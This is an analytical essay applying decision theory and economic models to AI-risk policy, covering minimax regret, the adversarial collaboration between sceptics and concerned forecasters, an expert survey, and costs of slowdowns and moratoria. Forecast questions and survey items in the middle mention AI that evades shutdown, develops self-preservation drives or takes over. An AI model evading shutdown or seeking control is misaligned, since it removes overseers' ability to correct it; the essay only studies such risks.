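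Minimizing the worst-case expected cost gives a lower cut-off here, the one that would be best if the prior were 31%. At that cut-off the expected cost is about 0.40 whether the system is dangerous or safe, so the prior doesn't affect it. Any range of priors that includes 31% gives the same cut-off. If every credible prior is below 31%, the cut-off depends only on the highest one.

No system in this example gets a partial restriction, because the noise in the indicator is enough to split borderline systems between the two actions. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues describe the same effect and credit Manski with the observation that sampling error can replace a lottery when a policymaker is not allowed to hold one.

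### Choosing the rule before or after the result

In the calculation above, the decision-maker chooses a cut-off before seeing a test result. They could instead wait for the result, update both ends of the range and apply the midpoint rule to the updated range. The two procedures always lead to the same action when there is a single prior, but they can lead to opposite actions when there are several.

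Suppose the score has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which is moderately reassuring. The cut-off chosen in advance corresponds to a ratio of 0.51, so the system may proceed. But updating the range of priors on this score gives posteriors from 0.11% to 23%. Their midpoint is 11.6%, above the break-even probability of 9.1%, so a decision-maker who uses the midpoint should restrict the system. Under this midpoint rule, the system may proceed only if the ratio is below 0.22. For any ratio between 0.22 and 0.51, the system may proceed if the decision-maker set the cut-off before seeing the score, but should be restricted if they update the range afterwards and use the midpoint.

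Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain such discrepancies by imagining an opponent who picks the worst prior for the decision-maker. If the decision-maker commits to a cut-off in advance, the opponent has to pick one prior for all possible results. If the decision-maker waits for the result, the opponent sees it too and can pick a prior to suit it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) expresses this formally: choosing after seeing the evidence amounts to judging a rule against a larger set of possibilities than the original priors allow.

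The discrepancy also arises in other problems. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues studied a policymaker who uses trial results to decide whether to introduce a policy in a new place, where its effect may differ by a limited amount. They found that the two procedures generally disagree, with or without randomising, and that more data can make disagreement more likely. When randomising is allowed, the procedures agree only if knowing the trial's true result would settle whether the policy helps or harms there.

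Critics call this dynamic inconsistency and consider it a serious flaw. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out that a person who follows such a rule may know before making the observation that they will change their mind about the best rule. For example, a developer might announce a threshold of 0.51, get a result of 0.3, and re-run the analysis. It would then restrict a system that its own policy allows.

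Committing to a cut-off before the test measurably lowers a developer's largest regret. A developer that always waits for the result ends up using a threshold of 0.22, which restricts 40% of safe systems. Its largest regret, calculated before the test, is 0.37, about two-thirds higher than the regret of 0.22 it would get by committing. If many systems will go through the same test, the developer should set the cut-off in advance and keep to it.

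The reply is less convincing for a regulator that has no policy in place and already has a single alarming or reassuring result. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, stresses that regret calculated in advance gives a guarantee about the procedure for producing recommendations, but not about the recommendation from one particular sample. Such a regulator has good reason to update its range of priors and apply the midpoint rule to the updated range.

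### Objections to using regret

Minimax regret depends only on the most extreme priors in the set. Raising the top of the range from 50% to 95% lowers the cut-off for an untested system from k = 3.0 to k = 1.1. Lowering the bottom from 0.38% to 0.01% changes the cut-off by only about 1%, although it greatly widens the disputed band. A regulator that uses this rule should therefore examine the highest estimates most carefully, since forecasters who want restrictions have a reason to exaggerate. Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can vary markedly with the possibilities the decision-maker includes, and that decision theory offers little guidance on which to include. They warn against including too few, which they call "incredible certitude", and against including so many that credible information is wasted.

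One remedy is to keep the extreme estimates but give them less influence. Halpern (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, assigns each prior a weight and multiplies the regret under that prior by it. Suppose the set contains the priors 0.38%, 3%, 10% and 50%, and the first three have a weight of 1. At k = 10, proceeding has a regret of 4.5 under the 50% prior. If that prior's weight is 0.1, the weighted regret is 0.45, which is less than the 0.96 for restricting, so the decision changes to proceeding. This happens whenever the weight is below about 0.21. Halpern's method also updates the weights as evidence comes in, but somebody still has to choose the initial weights, and anyone who can defend that choice is close to having a single probability distribution.

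Another compromise, the restricted Bayes rule, minimises expected loss under a best-guess prior but caps the expected loss in the worst state of the world, in case the guess is wrong. *Optimal Decision Rules for Simple Hypothesis Testing* (2018) describes this rule. With the same indicator, k = 10 and a best guess of 3%, the uncapped evidence threshold is 3.2. The test then lets through 34% of dangerous systems, so the expected loss from a dangerous system is 3.4. Capping that loss at 1 means letting through at most 10%, which lowers the threshold to 0.57 and raises the share of safe systems restricted from 6% to 24%. Officials can debate the cap openly, and extreme forecasts don't affect it.

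An action's regret also depends on which other options are available, because it is measured against the best one. At k = 2.5, minimax regret favors proceeding with an untested system, because proceeding has a largest regret of 0.75, compared with 0.99 for restricting. Suppose there is a third option, to restrict the system and pay for a search for the same flaw at other developers, which costs 1.2 if the system is safe and brings a net benefit of 0.8 if it is dangerous. This option is by far the best under the 50% prior, so it raises the largest regret of proceeding to 1.05. Its own regret is 1.18 under the 0.38% prior, while the largest regret of restricting without the search is still 0.99. Minimax regret therefore switches from proceeding to restricting when the search is added, even though the search isn't chosen.

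Some theorists consider this irrational. A defender of regret can answer that the new option showed how much better the decision-maker could have done in the dangerous case, which matters to someone who cares about missed opportunities. In practice, whoever drafts the list of options can steer the result by adding one that nobody intends to use. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the list in advance and including only options it has the money and legal power to carry out. Worst-case expected cost avoids the problem because its value for one option doesn't depend on the others, and in this example it favors restricting with or without the search.

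A Bayesian would object to choosing one threshold for a whole range of priors. For an untested system, the midpoint rule gives the same answer as averaging with a weight of one half on each extreme prior and zero on everything in between, and few people would defend those weights. The cut-off for the test also corresponds to a prior of 16.3%, so a Bayesian can ask why the decision-maker does not state a prior openly and average the estimates in the normal way.

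In defense of minimax regret, Guggenberger and Huang observe that a Bayesian rule can perform badly if its prior is false, whereas minimax regret limits the damage under every prior in the set. Dominitz and Manski add that there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior, so a precise average can give a false impression of knowledge. But they consider Bayes, worst-case and regret rules all reasonable, and don't claim that minimax regret is the wiser choice.

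The choice can matter a great deal. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, compared the two approaches using 100 models of the economy and the climate. They worked out the best emissions policy under each model and then calculated each policy's regret under all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated net emissions by 2050. Giving every model equal probability and maximising expected welfare produced a policy that took nearly thirty years longer. The main reason is that emitting too much carbon led to much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much had about four times the average regret of emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The policy with the smallest average regret also eliminated net emissions by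 2050, so the result did not depend only on the single worst case.

AI risk has a similar asymmetry when the cost ratio k is large, but the two approaches differ less. For an untested system, the arithmetic mean of the four priors is 15.8%, which favors restricting when k is above 5.3. Minimax regret favors restricting when k is above 3.0, so the two approaches lead to different actions only when k is between those values. With the normally distributed indicator at k = 10, minimax regret gives an evidence threshold of 0.51, almost the same as the 0.53 from the arithmetic mean. The thresholds are this close only by coincidence, since a Bayesian who used the median of the four priors instead would have a threshold of 1.4.

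## Separating disagreement about priors, evidence and costs

Two people who disagree about whether to restrict a system may disagree about the prior, about the strength of the evidence, or about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. On the log-odds scale introduced earlier, the three add up:

restrict when log-odds(p) + log(likelihood ratio) + log(k) > 0

If each person adds the logarithms of their prior odds, likelihood ratio and cost ratio, subtracting one person's sum from another's splits their disagreement into three differences in the same units. A tenfold difference in any of the three is about 3.3 bits. Without logarithms, the three terms multiply, and the rule is to restrict when the product is above 1.

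In this example, Ben and Carla each differ from Ana by a factor of 10 on every term.

| Person | Prior odds of danger | Likelihood ratio | Cost ratio k | Product | Sum in bits | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 (a prior of 9.1%) | 5 | 100 | 50 | +5.6 | Restrict |
| Ben | 0.01 (a prior of 1.0%) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | −4.3 | Proceed |
| Carla | 0.01 (a prior of 1.0%) | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | +2.3 | Restrict |

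Ana and Ben differ on the prior, the evidence and the cost ratio. All three differences make Ana more inclined to restrict, and they add up to 10 bits, a factor of 1,000. If Ben adopted Ana's position on just one of them, his product would rise to 0.5 and he would still proceed. He would restrict only if he adopted her position on at least two.

Ana and Carla both choose to restrict, but for different reasons. After the evidence, Ana puts the probability of danger at 33%. Carla puts it at 0.5% but restricts because she considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Their agreement is fragile. If Carla adopted Ana's cost ratio of 100, her odds of danger multiplied by that ratio would be 0.5, below the threshold of 1, so she would proceed while Ana would still restrict. The same split would occur if a new test gave a result that both of them read as a likelihood ratio of 0.1.

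### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. The 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers selected participants for their opposing views, the size of the gap between the groups does not show how common either view is.

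Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or less than $1 trillion of annual output, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which both tried to summarise the other's view. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their long-range forecasts. The organisers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and developed a few into questions that took about an hour each.

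The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, which narrowed the gap in log-odds from 8.4 bits to 7.7. The discussion accounts for only part of this small change, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Small movements are common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

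The participants' conditional forecasts show how each group would interpret a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio a group implicitly assigns to an event is the group's odds of catastrophe if the event happens, divided by its initial odds. The table uses group medians, with the sceptics' figure first in each pair.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Implied likelihood ratio |
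|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1%; 25% | 1.0%; 25% | 10; 1.0 |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25%; 5% | 1.3%; 17% | 13; 0.6 |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2%; 11.5% | 0.2%; 40% | 2; 2 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3%; 20% | 0.1%; 6% | 1; 0.2 |

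A war would double both the sceptics' and the concerned participants' odds. Because they agree about that evidence, the gap between them in log-odds would stay the same, but the gap in percentage points would grow from 25 to 40. They disagree most about deadly AI incidents, which the sceptics would treat as strong evidence of danger and the median concerned participant as mild reassurance. The concerned group's median is unreliable, though. When concerned participants spent only ten minutes on a version of the question, their median rose to 37%, and after an hour's work individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

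These ratios are rough, because each median can come from a different person. On the first question, the concerned group's medians are 25% if evaluators find the dangerous abilities and 22.8% if they don't. Nobody who started at 25% could consistently give both answers, since the starting figure has to be a weighted average of the two.

The first question was still the best the participants found for bringing the groups together. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will report these abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing.

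The expected effect is small partly because the sceptics think a positive finding is very unlikely. Someone whose probability is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that it will ever rise to 1%, because their probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If evaluators did report these abilities, then going by the medians, the gap would fall from 8.4 bits to about 5.

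Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement:

- **Poor engagement or understanding.** They found moderate evidence against this. Each group could summarise the other's arguments in much the same terms as the other group used.
- **Different short-range expectations.** These explained little. No single question accounted for more than about 5–10% of the gap, though nobody measured what several answers together would do.
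- **Different long-range expectations.** The evidence for this was substantial. Both groups thought that AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for sceptics, 88% for concerned participants). But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. Over the next thousand years, they gave 30% and 40% to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.
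- **Different worldviews.** They kept this one too, on the basis of participants' reasoning and not a separate test. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

The last explanation is that the groups disagree about how much weight an argument deserves. If one group thinks a theoretical argument makes danger ten times as likely and the other thinks it changes nothing, they differ by 3.3 bits before either has seen a test result. It is hard to say whether that difference belongs to the prior or to the evidence. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree if their posteriors and rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*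 notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. In the collaboration, the assumption about rationality also looks doubtful, because neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to move much towards its forecasts.

The organisers did not ask anyone for a cost ratio, but some sceptics volunteered views that imply a high one. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response. Those two probabilities differ by 5 bits. If the response is to restrict an untested system, restricting at 1% requires a cost ratio of at least 99, and anyone with such a ratio would also restrict at 25%.

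### What the 2025 survey adds

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a different explanation, which is that many AI experts have never encountered the arguments about existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

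Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that developers can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Respondents were mostly unfamiliar with safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that developers can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

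Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement with the arguments, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme on AI safety.

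The survey included a small experiment on this point, in which respondents read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to establish an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had much longer exposure and still ended with an estimate of 0.12%, but most of them were superforecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently.

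Respondents to the survey rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), some bearing on probability and others on cost. For the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. For the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, the averages were 2.14, 2.29 and 1.86, in the same order. The three groups therefore differed much more about the danger than about the cost of caution, although supporting safety work is easier than supporting a restriction on one's own product. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone with a low prior and a high cost ratio could consistently hold both views.

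### Where the three terms run together

The sum is useful only if each consideration is counted once. A published forecast is its author's posterior, so a decision-maker who adopts it as a prior has already included the evidence the author took into account. Suppose a forecaster began at 2.2%, saw reports of AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers, judged them to have a likelihood ratio of 5 and published a figure of 10%. A regulator who takes the 10% as a prior and applies the same reports again arrives at 36%. With a cost ratio of 5, the break-even probability is 17%, so counting the evidence twice changes the decision from proceeding to restricting. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% raises this problem because he gave it in September 2026, after several companies had disclosed such incidents.

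The line between the prior and the evidence is partly a matter of convention. Moving a fact from one to the other changes both terms but not their sum. Two people can therefore say how much of their disagreement is about the prior only if they first agree on a date or a list of facts that separates the prior from the evidence.

The collaboration's forecasts, like many published ones, also assumed some response from society. One concerned participant lowered a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely than before. Sceptics also counted on human reactions. They gave a median probability of 20.4% that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for reasons such as coordinated decisions or high costs, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Part of the gap between the groups therefore comes from disagreement about whether people will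 restrict AI.

The cost ratio depends partly on moral judgements that evidence about AI cannot settle. Suppose two people agree on every fact, and that a false alarm harms only people alive today. One counts only those people and has a cost ratio of 100. The other also counts future generations, giving them nine times the total weight of people alive today, which makes a catastrophe ten times as bad and raises the ratio to 1,000. The two ratios differ by 3.3 bits, about the same as the difference between priors of 1% and 9%.

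The choice of event also brings moral judgements into the prior. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because some of the probability had moved from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which did not count under the project's definition. Anyone who considers a takeover just as bad would see no reduction in danger. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement made a related complaint, estimating that extinction accounts for perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the AI-risk debate on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones.

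### Wording the questions

The wording of the collaboration's prompt made it easy to mix the terms. Participants were asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively", which could mean either what the event would cause or what it would reveal about the world in 2030. Most seem to have chosen the second reading. Someone who did might raise their forecast on learning that the United States had passed AI regulations, even if they expected the regulations to help, because alarming developments might have led to the regulations. A regulator can't use such an answer to estimate how much danger a restriction would remove.

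An interviewer can reduce the mixing by defining the dangerous event and its deadline, and then asking for each term separately:

1. **Prior.** "Ignore all test results for this system and everything published after 1 January. If the developer proceeds and nobody adds new restrictions, what is the chance that the system causes this event by the deadline?" Respondents should be able to answer in odds, such as 1 in 5,000.
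2. **Evidence.** "Of 1,000 systems that are dangerous in this sense, how many would produce this test result? Of 1,000 safe ones, how many would?" The ratio of the answers is the likelihood ratio, and the respondent's prior doesn't enter it.
3. **Effect of restricting.** "Suppose the system is certainly dangerous, and a court blocks its release for a reason unrelated to safety. How much of the harm would still happen?" The unrelated reason stops respondents from treating the restriction as a sign of danger.
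4. **Costs.** "How many needless six-month delays of safe systems would you accept to prevent this harm once?" The interviewer should ask this twice, first counting only people alive today and then including future generations. Reducing the answer by the share of harm that would still happen gives the cost ratio.

Finally, the interviewer asks whether the respondent would restrict the system and compares the answer with the sum. If the two conflict, the respondent can say which answer to revise or name a consideration that the questions did not cover.

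Even well-worded questions work only if people can predict how they would react to evidence. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their forecasts very little, yet several cut their forecasts after seeing policymakers pay more attention to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also dropped 13 conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent. Asking respondents for the likelihood ratio again once the result is known would show whether they stand by their earlier answers.

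## When the gap between superforecasters and AI experts changes a decision

The gap between the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, matters for some policies and not for others. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of a loss L. If p is the probability that the loss occurs without the measure, the expected benefit is p × r × L, so the measure is worth taking when

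p > C/(r × L)

The gap changes the decision only if the break-even probability, C / (r × L), lies between the two groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%. This means that r × L must be between 33 and 263 times C. Outside that range, both groups should choose the same action. The break-even probability has the form 1/k, where k is r × L divided by C, because society pays C whether or not the danger is real.

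The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million. At that value, removing 1% of the extinction risk is worth $380 per American by the superforecasters' estimate and $3,000 by the experts'. A measure that costs $1,000 per person for each 1% of the risk removed is therefore worthwhile only by the experts' estimate. At $100 it would be worthwhile by both estimates, and at $10,000 by neither.

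This yardstick counts only people alive today and assumes the catastrophe happens soon. But the tournament's forecasts ran to 2100, and the later a catastrophe happens, the fewer years of life people alive today would lose, which raises the break-even probabilities.

The table applies the test to five measures, roughly in order of how much they would disrupt AI development. The last two columns give the share of the risk that each measure must remove to be worth adopting. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts changes the decision if the share the measure would actually remove lies between those two figures.

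| Measure | Cost | Share it must remove if the risk is 0.38% | Share it must remove if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and testing | $30 per American (assumed) | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Safety research at 1% of GDP for ten years | $8,500 per American | 22% | 2.8% |
| Withholding one release for six months | $100 per American (assumed) | 26% of that release's risk | 3% of that release's risk |
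| One-year slowdown of the whole industry | As bad as a 0.19% risk of extinction | 50% | 6% |
| Permanent moratorium | As bad as a 4.9% risk of extinction | Impossible | Impossible |

### Reporting, testing and research

At the assumed $30 per person, incident reporting and testing would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion a year for a decade. Superforecasters should support the programme if it removes at least about 0.08% of the risk. Tests and reports reduce the risk only if somebody acts on them, but even a small chance that they lead a developer to fix a serious flaw would probably be enough. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, the figure usually attributed to Yann LeCun, would need the programme to remove 3% of it, which is harder to assume.

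Spending on safety research is the one measure with a detailed economic model. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.38%, his equations give 5.3%, and if it is 3%, they give 27%. Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best policy is to spend nothing.

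Those shares look too high because the model measures spending against ten years' income but the value of a life against one year's. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about 0.4 years' income at Jones's value of life. Measuring both in annual income raises the break-even risk tenfold, to 2.4%. Optimal spending would then be zero at the superforecasters' risk estimate and about 2.7% of GDP a year at the AI experts' estimate.

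The corrected break-even falls between the two groups' figures, but it depends heavily on guesses about effectiveness. Both groups would spend if the money were seven times as effective as Jones assumes, and neither would if it were a fifth as effective. Both would also spend if they counted three future generations, each as large as the present one, and valued a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average adult, as Jones does.

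The first few billion dollars may well do more good than the model implies. In the model, returns hardly diminish until spending reaches a sizeable share of GDP, but a small field probably still has cheap and useful projects. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Superforecasters and AI experts could easily agree that spending should rise from a level like that and still disagree about whether it should ever reach 1% of GDP.

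Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure for AI. He doesn't claim that the response was the right size. It does show that governments and individuals have accepted large costs to reduce a risk this small, although people were already dying of Covid.

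### One release and a one-year slowdown

If the century's risk is divided among 100 equally risky and independent releases, each has about a 0.004% chance of causing extinction by the superforecasters' estimate and 0.03% by the experts'. Eliminating one release's risk is then worth about $380 per American by the first estimate and $3,000 by the second. Withholding a flagship model for six months is assumed to cost $100 per person in lost revenue for the developer and lost benefits for users.

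A developer that uses the six-month delay to repair a known flaw might remove most of the release's risk, and both superforecasters and AI experts should then support the delay. If a rival launches a similar model within weeks, the delay may remove almost none of the risk, and neither group should support it. The groups should disagree when the delay would remove between 3% and 26% of the risk, which is enough for the experts but not for the superforecasters. An alarming test result lowers the requirement for both groups. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the superforecasters' requirement falls from 26% to 2.6%.

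The estimated cost of a slowdown comes from an earlier model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). The model compares a world without advanced AI, where consumption grows by 2% a year, with a world that uses it, where consumption grows by 10% a year but there is a one-time risk that everyone dies. Jones asks whether to use AI at all, but the same equations also give the cost of starting a year later.

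Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a coefficient of 2, a year's delay is as bad as a 0.19% risk of extinction. The delay is then worthwhile under the superforecasters' estimate of the danger only if it removes at least half of that danger, but under the AI experts' estimate, removing 6% is enough. At a coefficient of 3, the requirements fall to 29% and about 4%.

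Delaying AI is much worse if AI would also help people live longer. If AI halved the death rate, then with a coefficient of 2, a year's delay would be as bad as a 0.64% risk of extinction. Superforecasters estimate a lower risk than that from AI, so they should reject a year's delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. AI experts should still accept the delay if it removed at least 21% of the risk they estimate.

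Nobody knows how much danger a year of extra safety work would remove. If it removed 1% of the danger, one of the rates in Bostrom's tables, neither group should support the slowdown for the sake of safety. If it removed 10%, only the experts should support it, unless AI would also lengthen lives, in which case both groups should reject it. So for plausible guesses, the decision often depends on which group's estimate of the danger is used.

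### A moratorium

A permanent moratorium gives up all of AI's benefits to remove its risk. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk at which using AI is still better than a moratorium.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives doubled | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives doubled | Infinite wealth, less discounting | Infinite wealth, less discounting, lives doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
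| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

Only three of the 18 cut-offs lie between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and all three assume a risk aversion of 3 and that AI doesn't lengthen lives. At those cut-offs, superforecasters should use AI and AI experts should support the moratorium. At the other 15, both should use AI, although one of these cut-offs, 3.1%, is very close to the experts' figure.

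Risk aversion has such a large effect because it limits how much extra wealth can add to the value of life. Jones assumes that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 in the United States. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, life today has a value of 6, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7, while extinction would reduce it to 0. With a coefficient of 3, the limit is 6.5. With a coefficient of 1 or below there is no limit, so in the model infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

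The limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because they add years instead of consumption per year. In the table, "lives doubled" means the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

Someone who discounts the future less could reasonably accept either less or more extinction risk from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Extinction destroys more of what they value, so the cut-off for infinite wealth at a coefficient of 3 drops from 2.6% to 0.9%. But they also value the longer lives of future people more, so if AI doubles lifespans, the cut-off rises from 27% to 91%.

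Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and reach more extreme answers. They assume that AI takes over decision-making, that consumption then grows by 5% to 40% a year, and that misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The tolerable risk is 5.5% to 91% with a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), and about 0.0001% to 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. Both tournament groups should go ahead in the first case and refuse in the second, so the gap between their forecasts doesn't change the decision under either assumption.

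Growiec and Prettner's figures for a risk aversion of 2 are thousands of times lower than Jones's, mainly because they place a much higher value on being alive. Their published cut-offs fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. At a risk aversion of 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value of life into their equations, with AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, raises the tolerable risk from about 0.001% to 7.8%. Both superforecasters and AI experts would then go ahead instead of refusing. For the cut-off to fall between the two groups' estimates of 0.38% and 3%, a year of life would have to be worth roughly 17 to 141 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner call their result realistic because most people have a risk aversion of about 2, but it depends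 at least as much on the value they give to life.

By contrast, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discussed earlier, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. The break-even probabilities from its simplest model were far above both groups' figures, so that model favors launching on either estimate. If people have 40 years left on average, the gap changes the decision only if a successful outcome would add between about two months and 15 months to their lives. Both groups would refuse for a smaller gain and launch for a larger one.

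In the paper, Bostrom recommends that in many settings we move quickly to the necessary capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. He stresses that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which would aim to minimise existential risk, and left out other important factors. Critics object to the general direction of the argument. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

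These models assume a single decision-maker, but a moratorium needs several governments to agree, and each has to consider what happens if it stops and a rival continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each either race or pause. A racing state is more likely to win against a pausing one, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states. The harm from losing control is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.

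Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about the technology is low. According to the formulas, a state then prefers to match its rival's pause if losing control is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It prefers to pause while its rival races only if losing control is more than 8.9 times as bad.

The model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so lowering the danger also lowers the speed gain. As a result, the prior barely affects the threshold for matching a pause. Replacing 15% with 3% raises it to 3.3, and replacing 15% with 0.38% raises it to 3.9. If the speed gain stays as it was at 15% and only the danger changes, the thresholds are 12 for a 3% risk and 101 for 0.38%. A government that considers losing control 50 times as bad as winning is good would then join a pause if it believed the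 experts and break it if it believed the superforecasters.

### Whether precise probabilities matter

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether this kind of calculation is worth doing. A forum post, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, argues that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century would be enough to make AI the most important existential risk. It also argues that the list of worthwhile projects would be much the same at 1% and at 99%, because people need to try as many things as possible, and quickly. The author challenges readers to name a project they would fund at one of these probabilities but not the other.

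A reader who works on prioritisation replied that their experience was the opposite, and that they would prefer credible probabilities to billions of dollars for risk reduction. Probabilities determine how large a budget each cause should have, how long a company should delay a deployment for safety testing, and whether a government should race. Whether racing seems sensible or reckless depends on whether someone fears a rival's misuse of AI more than an accident. The author later conceded that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" was a better description of what doesn't matter.

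The superforecasters' 0.38% is below the post's 1%, so the post's argument doesn't directly cover the gap between the two groups. Its claim about ranking still mostly holds, at least for AI compared with nuclear war. Each group's median for extinction by nuclear war was about a fifth of its figure for AI, so both groups should rank AI as the larger extinction risk, although that doesn't settle where an extra dollar would do the most good.

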